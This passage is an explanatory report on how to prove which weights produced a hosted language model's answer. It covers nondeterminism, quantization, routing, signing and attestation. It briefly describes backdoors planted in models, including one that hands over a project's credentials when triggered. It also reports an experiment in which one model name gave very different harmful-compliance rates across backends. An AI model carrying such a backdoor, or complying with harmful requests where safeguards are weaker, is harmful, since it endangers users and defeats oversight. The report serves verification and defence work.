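# Proving which model weights produced an AI output: the missing standard and what is used in its place

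## Hosted models and the question of which weights answered

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. It computes these probabilities from the text so far and its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. The weights and the model's code together determine how it responds. A checkpoint is one saved, fixed set of weights. Developers produce many checkpoints and can release several under one product name in a year.

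Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download a model such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, keep the file and run it on their own machines. Other models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, have closed weights, and customers reach them over a network. A model used this way is called a hosted model. The customer sends text to someone else's computers and gets text back, but never holds the weights. The company that runs the model (the host) can be different from the company that trained it (the developer). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes Claude running on three kinds of chip and reaching customers through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

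This arrangement leaves a gap in the records of any organisation that bases decisions on a hosted model. The organisation can usually show what the answer was. It usually cannot show which weights produced it, and as of December 2026 there is no accepted standard for proving that. (The phrase "model provenance" covers this question and several others, such as who trained a model and from what.)

### From request to answer

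A request to a hosted model contains text, a model name and a few settings. The name may be a snapshot, which is a dated name that the provider says will not change, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer checkpoint. The name returned with the answer is not always more exact than the one requested. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a test of six services on 1 September 2026, logged the identifier in every response. It lists the one from Mistral's service as "mistral-large-latest", which has the form of an alias. None of the six services disclosed its default settings for choosing tokens.

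A router may then decide which of several models answers, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheaper one. The service also has to assign the request to a group of machines, and this step can fail without the customer seeing an error. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025).

Filters around a hosted model can also change which model answers. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes one such arrangement. A safety classifier can decline a request to certain Claude models. If the customer has switched on the fallback option, the service runs the same request on a second model, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the conversation's next turns can go straight to the second model. Those responses still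 include the model's name but lack the marker that shows a handoff. A customer can reconstruct what happened only by saving the model name and any handoff marker along with the text.

WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered some answers without notice. The safeguards applied where the company suspected distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic now sends such requests to another model and makes the switch visible.

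The model that answers a request may not use the weights in the form in which the developer trained them. Quantization stores weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a 24-billion-parameter model make yes-or-no decisions about people from income, employment, mortgage and hospital records. Switching from strict 32-bit arithmetic to a common 8-bit serving set-up changed 3,059 of 89,133 decisions. On the employment records, the 8-bit set-up selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the 32-bit reference. The two set-ups also used different serving software, so quantization does not explain the whole difference, but the 8-bit set-up's software changed only 479 decisions when run at 16 bits.

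The software that runs a model also affects its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held weights, prompts and hardware fixed and changed only this software. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a benchmark of school mathematics problems with one program and 61.9% with another. They traced such differences partly to default settings that a user could correct and partly to arithmetic. A single setting can cause a much larger drop. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) cut a model's score on the same benchmark from 93.18% to 0.08% by limiting answers to eight tokens, so that the text stopped before it reached a result.

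The served configuration is everything that shapes an answer: the weights and their precision, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the filters, the sampling and routing settings, and the serving software. A silent change is a change the provider makes to any part of this configuration without telling the customer. The model path covers only the models, versions, routing choices and filters that one request passed through, listed in order.

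### Why the same weights can give different answers

Suppose that none of this changes. Two identical requests to the same checkpoint can still produce different answers, most obviously because the choice of each token normally involves chance. The model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

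It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. If "eligible" has a 60% chance and "ineligible" 40% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes roughly 69 to 31 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0, by convention, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Fixing the seed, the starting value for the random-number generator, also makes the draws repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling and does not prevent differences in the scores themselves.

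Those differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that a language model's answer to the same request varies mainly with how many other people are using the service at that moment. A busy server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums, and therefore their results. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server normally repeats its arithmetic exactly. The paper therefore considers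 it mostly wrong to blame the variation on processors in a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation.

The lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The replacements were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test run.

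Tiny rounding differences matter only where two tokens are nearly tied, but near-ties are common. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs choose different words, every later token builds on different text. With sampling switched off, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On a larger set of problems, the standard deviation was about one point. The variation almost vanished in 32-bit arithmetic.

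Earlier requests can also affect an answer. Servers save time by keeping and reusing the intermediate results for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that, with one request at a time and no sampling, this reuse changed the course of 37.4% of multi-step tasks for a model at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at four-bit. Without reuse, every repeated run matched to the last token. In a related test on mathematics problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. The saved results are not part of the request, so a customer who archived everything they sent would still lack some of what determined the reply.

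Differences in arithmetic alone rarely change a decision when a model only has to score two labels. In Zhang and Chu's experiments, a slightly relaxed form of 32-bit arithmetic changed 41 of a smaller model's 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, affecting overlapping but different sets of people. Models that write out their reasoning before reaching a conclusion are more likely to be affected, because an early difference can grow over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

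The test closest to official casework is in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026). Suzuki took 14 commercial deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where a deployment is one model reached through one company's service, and asked each to judge from regulatory documents whether a medical device met a stated requirement. Suzuki sent 70 such requests five times a day on two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied". Five runs of one request to Claude Opus 5.5 on a single day produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine".

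Much of this variation is probably ordinary sampling. Eight of the deployments did not accept a temperature of 0, and the four Google ones accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, but through Anthropic's own interface it still changed its label on 4 of the 70 requests. Repeatable answers are possible, but the host has to set up the server to produce them. When Suzuki ran an open-weight Gemma model on a private server with batch effects removed, all 700 outputs repeated exactly. When batch effects were not removed and eight requests arrived at once, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the label on 5.

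### A refused claim

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A benefits agency uses a hosted model to assess claims for disability support. The model reads each file and writes a recommendation with reasons, and an official signs the decision. On 3 March the model produces an assessment that one claimant's medical evidence does not cover the whole qualifying period, and the agency refuses the claim. The claimant appeals. In September an auditor asks the agency which weights produced the assessment.

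The auditor wants to know which checkpoint assessed the claim because the agency tested the model on old claims before adopting it, and approved it based on the results. If a different checkpoint assessed this claim, those tests are not evidence of how the claim was handled. Knowing the checkpoint would establish which test results apply, but it would not explain the refusal, since the same weights might have recommended approval a minute later.

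The agency holds a model name, a date and the text of the assessment. It lacks:

- the checkpoint to which the name pointed on 3 March;
- any record of whether a router or filter passed the claim to another model;
- the numerical precision, serving software, system prompt and sampling settings in use;
- the state of the server at that moment, including its load and its stored results;
- evidence for any of these that does not rest on the provider's word.

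Sending the claim through again in September would prove little. If the answer is again refusal, a different checkpoint could easily have agreed with the first. If it is approval, the provider may have changed the model, or the same model may have answered differently by chance. Reading the reasons more closely is unlikely to help either. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models, now old, 500 hard legal questions 20 times each at temperature 0. The models switched the winning party on between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in either answer, only a different weighing of the arguments.

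An exact replay would need the same hardware and software as well as the same weights. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) restricts valid replays to a single fixed combination of hardware and software, because changing the chip or software version can alter the output even without batch effects. Six months later, the agency cannot restore the March combination, and the host may not be able to either.

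### One output and a period of service

The auditor wants to know which weights produced one particular output. This is easily confused with the question of whether the service changed over a period, here between March and September. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* gives an example of the second question, in which a public agency tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The agency cannot tell whether the cause was an update, a moved alias, a new safety policy, chance or a flaw in its own test.

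Whether the provider changed the checkpoint and which model assessed this claim are separate questions. The provider might have kept the same checkpoint from March to September, but a filter might have sent this claim to a fallback model on 3 March. Or the provider might have replaced the checkpoint in June, which would not affect an assessment made in March.

Investigating a period and investigating a single output also require different evidence. A customer can investigate a period by sending the same questions many times and comparing the answers, provided it began early enough and allows for ordinary variation. One day's measurements may not capture that variation. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every request within each day, but on one or two requests, depending on the route, the label changed on the second day while the model name stayed the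 same. A single output can't be tested by repetition, so proof about it has to come from something the host's systems recorded or signed when they produced it, or from a link between the text and the weights that somebody can check later. If repeated tests had shown that about 2% of March requests went to a weaker model, the agency would have good reason to review its March refusals, but it still would not know whether this claim was among the 2%.

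## What "the same model" can mean

Suppose the provider tells the auditor that on 3 March it served the agency "the same model" the agency had tested. The provider could mean any of four claims. In each, X is the checkpoint the agency tested.

- Lineage: this model derives from X. Its weights came from X's weights through further training or some other process.
- File identity: this file, or set of files, is an exact copy of X, byte for byte.
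- Serving identity: X's weights computed this particular output.
- Behavioural equivalence: this service answers requests as X did in the tests, within a stated tolerance.

The auditor asked about serving identity, which is about one event. Lineage is a relation between two models, file identity is about data on a disk, and behavioural equivalence is about a service's answers to many requests.

No claim in the list guarantees the next. A fine-tuned version of X (one with further training on a smaller set of examples) derives from X but has different weights. A host can store an exact copy of X but answer with another model. X itself can answer under a new system prompt and recommend refusal where it used to recommend approval. Some claims do imply earlier ones, since an exact copy of X also derives from X. But behavioural equivalence implies none of the other three, because a model trained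 to imitate X might match it on every question a tester asks.

Behavioural equivalence is the hardest of the four to define, since identical requests can get different answers even when nothing has changed. The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. Let $P_S(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the service gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $P_X(y \mid x)$ the same probability for X in the configuration that the agency tested. The service is equivalent to X on a set of requests $D$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every $x$ in $D$

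$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P_S(y \mid x) - P_X(y \mid x)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

If X recommends approving a claim 60% of the time and the service does so 55% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.05. Someone has to choose $D$, $\varepsilon$ and what counts as an answer. A service might match X when only the recommendation counts, but not when the reasons count too. It might also match X on disability claims but not on housing claims.

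### Lineage and how to test it

Lineage matters most to people who download models. A security team may need to know whether a model inherits a flaw from its parent, and a lawyer may need to know whether it inherits a restrictive licence. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines two models as related if one started its training from the other's trained weights, if one learned from the other by distillation, if a mechanical process such as quantization or merging turned one into the other, or if they are identical copies. Models connected by a chain of these steps are also related.

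Two models do not have a lineage link just because they share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), training data, benchmark scores or a family name. Cisco treats Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B as unrelated because neither model's weights came from the other's. A new version of a commercial model could have almost the same name as the old one but no lineage link to it.

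Distillation is an awkward case for this definition. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the company VAIL, points out that formal distillation creates a lineage link, while training on text that another model generated does not. In practice the two can be almost the same procedure, since in both cases one model learns from another's output.

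Weight comparison can detect many of these relationships because training normally starts from random numbers. Two models of the same design, trained separately, end up with weights that have almost nothing in common, even if their answers are similar. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so a descendant stays close to its parent. One way to measure closeness is to write out the corresponding weights of each model as long lists, $a$ and $b$, and compute their cosine similarity:

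$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Identical lists have a similarity of 1, while unrelated lists of $n$ random numbers centred on zero typically have a similarity within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of 0. A single table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has nearly 17 million entries, so $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.0002, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a similarity of even 0.1.

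Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program, combines this measurement with four others. It begins by comparing the models' architecture descriptions, which takes milliseconds, and stops there if they settle the matter. Otherwise it reads the weights and compares:

- the geometry of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model;
- the sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often each token appeared in training;
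- the normalization layers, small components that rescale numbers between steps and change little in fine-tuning;
- the way the overall magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the weights themselves, by cosine similarity on a sample of layers.

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and classifies two models as related if they score 0.70 or above. If it cannot compute one of the measurements, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others. It reports tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the score, since unrelated models often share a tokenizer. It can also compare a single model with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models to look for a likely parent.

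The kit's quick first stage fits poorly with Cisco's own definition. Cisco says identical architecture specifications are enough to classify two models as related, but its definition cites Llama-2 and Open LLaMA as unrelated models with the same architecture. The kit did classify that pair correctly, so the first stage evidently passes at least some such pairs to the second.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one of half the width, or replacing a model's whole vocabulary. These are all derived models, so the kit apparently missed four of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matched none of the unrelated ones. That is a good result, but 56 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%, and Cisco chose both the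 pairs and the scoring formula.

Chang and colleagues tried the kit on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which NVIDIA has documented as descending from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or its own weights. For each Nemotron model, they found the 15 models with the most similar weights in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue. They made up 20.9% of the similar models found for Qwen-based Nemotrons, 11.9% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and none for the Llama-based ones.

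VAIL's method, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, ranked the three groups in the same order in a larger catalogue. Qwen models made up 28.1%, 20.4% and 3.9% of the groups' neighbours, compared with 14.9% of the catalogue. This time the models built on NVIDIA's own weights also exceeded that baseline. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out differences between the catalogues or the methods as the cause. They treat similarity of either kind as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of descent.

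Cisco's kit needs the weights of both models, so the benefits agency cannot use it on a closed model. VAIL's method needs the scores a model gives candidate tokens, which most hosted services do not return in full.

### Composer 2

Customers of a hosted model don't have its weights, so they depend largely on the provider to disclose which model it was built from. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor presented it in launch materials as its own new model and named no outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

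A developer named Fynn intercepted requests from the Cursor editor and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", VentureBeat reported. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. A Cursor executive confirmed the connection within hours of Fynn posting about it, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement made through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

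The discovery depended on luck. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon closed the gap in Composer 2 as well. The identifier was also weak evidence on its own, because it was only a label and whoever ran the service could have written anything there. Cursor's confirmation settled the question. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the derivation: Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Under Cisco's definition this is direct descent, and a statement from the developer that names the parent and the method is one of the three kinds of evidence that Cisco accepts. (The others are direct verification of the checkpoints and authoritative analysis by a third party.)

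Knowing the lineage tells a Composer 2 customer little about the model's answers. The extra training changed the weights, so the hashes of Composer 2's files would not match those of the public Kimi files. A customer also could not assume that Kimi K2.5's test results still applied.

### Hashing and signing a model

File identity is much easier to prove if the person checking has the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

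A large model usually consists of many files, including several for the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends a single signature covering all of them. If each file had its own signature, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and the files could drift out of step with one another. The procedure in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) goes roughly as follows:

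1. The publisher computes a hash of each file. It can hash very large files in portions, so that several processors share the work.
2. The publisher lists every file with its hash in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same list always produces the same bytes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature with the model.
4. The user checks that the signature is valid and comes from a publisher that the user's organisation trusts.
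5. The user recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if any of them differs.

The signature is needed because a hash does not identify who published it. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site can also replace the hash beside it, but cannot sign a new manifest in the publisher's name without the publisher's key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which CoSAI recommends. OpenSSF (2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

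A thief who steals a signing key can sign malicious models with it. The specification therefore also supports Sigstore, a system in which the publisher proves control of an online account and receives a certificate for a short-lived key. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every model signature in Sigstore's public log, where entries are permanent. Users could then confirm they had received the same version as everyone else, and publishers could look for signatures they never made. Few publishers took up an earlier signing scheme on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found it on fewer than 2% of models.

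A valid signature shows who vouches for the files and that nobody has altered them since they were signed, but not that the model is safe or that the publisher describes it honestly. CoSAI lets users decide whom to trust, and they can stop trusting a publisher caught making false claims.

File identity is also stricter than having the same weights. Saving identical numbers in another file format changes the hash, and model-sharing sites often offer one model in several formats. If the hashes don't match, the next step would be to load both versions and compare the numbers.

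In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint advice on the risks of running open-weight models, which Scovetta announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). They tell companies to check a model's signature before testing its behaviour and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They write, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

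Backdoors are a good reason for that order. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Help Net Security reported that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When the model ran inside a coding tool and met the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A benchmark that never includes the trigger could easily rate the altered model equivalent to the original, even though their hashes would differ.

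### Where the guarantee ends

A model signature protects the files from when the publisher signs them until the user checks them. CoSAI advises checking just before the model is loaded from disk into memory, which leaves little time for tampering. But the signature does not cover what happens after that. The serving software may convert the weights to a lower precision as it loads them, or add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular task. The host may also load the verified model on one machine and answer from another. In all these cases, the signed files on disk are unchanged and still pass the check.

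The output does not contain the manifest or any other link to the files. If the host gave the agency a signed manifest for checkpoint X, the agency would learn that the developer had vouched for a certain set of files. Even if an inspector found those exact files at the host, the agency would not know that they had produced the assessment of 3 March. Signing lets the host check that it received what the developer released. To give the agency the same assurance, the host would need evidence about the running machine, for example through attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software and data it has loaded.

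### Four hard cases

The table applies the claims to four changes that a host might make after the agency has tested checkpoint X.

| What the host does | Does the model derive from X? | Is its file identical to X? | Did X compute the output? | Does the service answer as X did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a quantized copy of X | Yes | No | Depends on whether a quantized copy counts as X | Only testing can tell |
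| Runs X with a new system prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only testing can tell |
| Runs X with a changed filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the filter supplied the text | Not where the filter makes a difference |
| Sends the request to fallback model Y | Depends on Y | No | No | Only testing can tell |

Claims about which model is running are hardest to word when the model is quantized. A provider could truthfully say that it runs X at 8 bits, and an auditor could correctly reply that the agency tested different weight values. Zhang and Chu's 8-bit experiment suggests that the difference can matter in practice. CoSAI suggests having whoever makes a quantized version sign it as a separate model, so that the provider can name that exact version and the agency can test it. This does not help if the software lowers the precision only as it loads the original files, because the hash of those files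 still matches even though the computation uses different values.

A new system prompt can change how claimants are treated even if everything the provider says about the weights remains true. For example, the provider might add a standing instruction to treat missing information as a reason for caution. Even if the instruction had nothing to do with benefits, it could push the model towards refusal whenever a medical file has a gap. Examining the weights would not reveal the instruction. Chang and colleagues likewise note that a model's lineage stays the same when its host changes the system prompts or the documents it retrieves for the model.

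A changed filter is harder to notice, because it may affect very few requests. Suppose a new filter blocks files that describe self-harm in detail. Most disability claims would go through as before, and the average score on a benchmark might hardly move. But if $D$ included such files, the service would still fail the earlier definition of equivalence, which sets a limit for every request, not for the average. The filter also complicates serving identity. If it replaces the answer with a standard refusal message, X did not compute the text the agency received, even if X computed a draft that the filter discarded.

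When a request goes to a fallback model, serving identity fails, but the service as a whole may not have changed. If the fallback was switched on during the agency's tests, the agency approved a service that consisted of X and Y, and that service may be unchanged in March. But if none of the test files triggered the fallback, the agency has no evidence about how Y handles claims.

### What a hash of the weights can miss

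Whether a service answers a dangerous request may depend on parts of the service outside the weights. A researcher argued this on an online forum in 2026, based on an experiment with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 11 June the researcher simultaneously sent 100 harmful requests from a public test set through Google's own interface and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts. The model name, system prompt and sampling settings were the same on both. Eleven AI models from different companies graded the answers. By the median grade, 57% of the answers through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through Google.

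The researcher later used OpenRouter to send the same requests to two backends, which returned the same dated version name. One complied with 27% of the requests and the other with 2%, according to an automatic measure that looks for an explicit marker of compliance and can miss some harmful answers. As a control, the researcher ran two rounds through a single route, which gave nearly equal rates of about 19%. Behaviour under the dated version name also changed over time. By the same measure, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% in the first two rounds to 19% in the last, twelve days after the first.

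The experiment compared only answers, so it does not establish whether the two backends ran the same weights. One backend was much more permissive, and the cause could have been different weights, a hidden system prompt or some other setting. If the weights were the same, a hash of them would have matched on both backends and would not have revealed the cause. Some refusals on one backend, and none on the other, cited a numbered rule that was not in the researcher's instructions. This hints at a hidden prompt, though the model might have invented the rule.

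The experiment also covered only one alias and one router. The main comparison used 100 requests, with a single answer to each, at a temperature of 1. Between the first two rounds, 36 of the 100 decisions through OpenRouter changed. Only OpenRouter's own labels identify the backends, and nobody outside can see what it forwards to them. The gap is still too large and too consistent to be sampling noise, so it is good evidence that one model name can lead to services with very different safety behaviour, though it doesn't show how common this is.

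The argument about hashes does not depend on this experiment. Pape and colleagues found that serving software alone can change a model's scores, and a host can add a filter without changing the weights. Before relying on the agency's tests, its auditor would therefore need to know that the system prompt, filters and settings matched, as well as the checkpoint. A host could hash most of these like the weights, since a system prompt is only text and a manifest can list it beside the other files. It would be harder to show that the host was using those files when it produced the assessment.

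## Techniques for proving which weights ran

Three techniques can link an answer to the weight files a host used. The processor can sign a statement about what it has loaded, the host can supply a mathematical proof with the answer, or someone else who has the weights can redo part of the computation and compare results. The techniques differ mostly in whom the customer has to trust and how much extra work they require.

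### Attested hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the rest cannot read or alter. For AI services this is usually a whole virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version in which Intel's TDX protects the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU.

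The processor can also attest to what it has loaded. A host could turn such an attestation into evidence about a single answer by combining the designs in *Attestable Audit* (2026) and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026):

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and hashes the software that it loads at launch. This hash is the measurement.
2. The model-serving program inside the virtual machine loads the weights and hashes them as well.
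3. The program creates a signing key that never leaves the protected memory.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and the public half of the signing key. A certificate links the processor's own key to its manufacturer. The graphics chip supplies a report of its own.
5. For each answer, the program signs the request and the answer together with its key.
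6. The customer checks the certificates, compares both hashes with the expected values, and checks the signature on the answer.

Asking the hardware for a new attestation with every answer would be slow, so the system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at startup and then signs answers with the separate signing key, which is faster. One signature can also cover a batch of answers, and each recipient can check their own without seeing the others.

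The measurement at launch covers the serving program but not any weights that the program then loads from a disk, so without a hash of the weights it proves very little about which ones ran. The customer also has to know that the program hashes the weights it actually uses and reports the hash correctly. *Attestable Audit* solves this with an open-source program. Anyone can read the code and use the measurement to confirm that this code is running, while the weights stay secret. Reading the code would also show whether the program lowers the weights' precision or adds an adapter after loading them, which a signature on the files cannot show.

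The benefits agency has never held the weights of its closed model, so it cannot compute their hash. But if the service attested its answers while the agency was running its tests, the agency already has the hash from that time and can compare it with the hash attached to any later answer. *Attestable Audit* describes another way to link a hash to test results, in which an auditing program benchmarks the secret weights inside protected hardware and a certificate then ties their hash to the score.

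Signing each answer also makes rerouting and filtering detectable. If a router outside the protected machine sends a claim to another model, the answer arrives with no valid signature or with one tied to a different hash. If a filter rewrites the answer afterwards, the signature no longer matches the text. The program must also sign the system prompt, or at least its hash, because the hash of the weights does not cover it.

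All this slows the host only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel leaks, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*. Physical attacks have weakened some of this hardware, and the host is the one party that always has physical access to it.

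Companies already sell inference on attested hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's Azure service, which runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy that outsiders can verify. The policy names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, which make up most of the served configuration. The paper also adapts this approach to a public body that uses a model to assess grant applications, a case close to the agency's. A policy like Azure's limits what may run, but to prove what produced a particular assessment, the agency would also need to obtain and keep a signature on that assessment.

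### Weight Custody Manifests

Developers also want attestation, to stop whoever runs a model from copying it. In September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* set out the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open format for deciding which servers may unlock a set of confidential weights.

The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. It is signed by the developer and by a custodian, who runs the service that releases the decryption key. When a server requests the key, the service sends it a single-use challenge, and the server returns an attestation made for that challenge. If the measurement in the attestation is on the manifest's list, the service encrypts the key so that only that server can read it. The server must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the server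 must stop answering requests and wipe the key.

The Agentic AI Foundation ran a small example in which a server with an approved measurement received the key and a server with a changed measurement did not. The attestations were synthetic and the key was a placeholder, so the example tested the rule for releasing the key but no hardware. The specification has not reached version 1.0.

The scheme mainly protects the developer's weights, and the agency would benefit only indirectly. A record of key releases could show that a server running approved software had unlocked checkpoint X before 3 March, but not that this server or this model handled the claim.

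### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust any hardware. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. It then answers requests and supplies proofs that running the committed weights on the request produces the answer it returned. The customer can check a proof on an ordinary processor and never sees the weights.

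*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The host rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which becomes long sums of products. Some functions, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as equations, so the host instead proves that every pair of input and output it used appears in a fixed table.

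A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up. Suppose the host claims that

$$v = \sum_{x_1, \dots, x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $g$ is a polynomial that encodes the products. The sum has $2^n$ terms. The host sends a short polynomial in one variable, which should be

$$s_1(t) = \sum_{x_2, \dots, x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(t, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = v$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the host to show in the same way that the sum with $x_1$ fixed at $r_1$ equals $s_1(r_1)$. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. After the last round, only the value of $g$ at a single random point remains to be checked, and the host proves that value from its commitments.

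If $v$ is wrong, the host has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a random choice among $N$ numbers fails to expose the difference with probability at most $d/N$. With $d = 2$ and $N = 2^{124}$, that is less than one in $10^{36}$. In practice, the host derives the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't choose convenient ones, and an auditor can check the finished proof months later.

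Proving is slow because the host has to account for every intermediate number in the computation, and the arithmetic suits graphics chips badly. Xia and colleagues note that some systems work with numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds for one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems handle larger models and are much faster:

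| System | Model | Longest text (tokens) | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 2.6 | under 200 kB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | about 16,000 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
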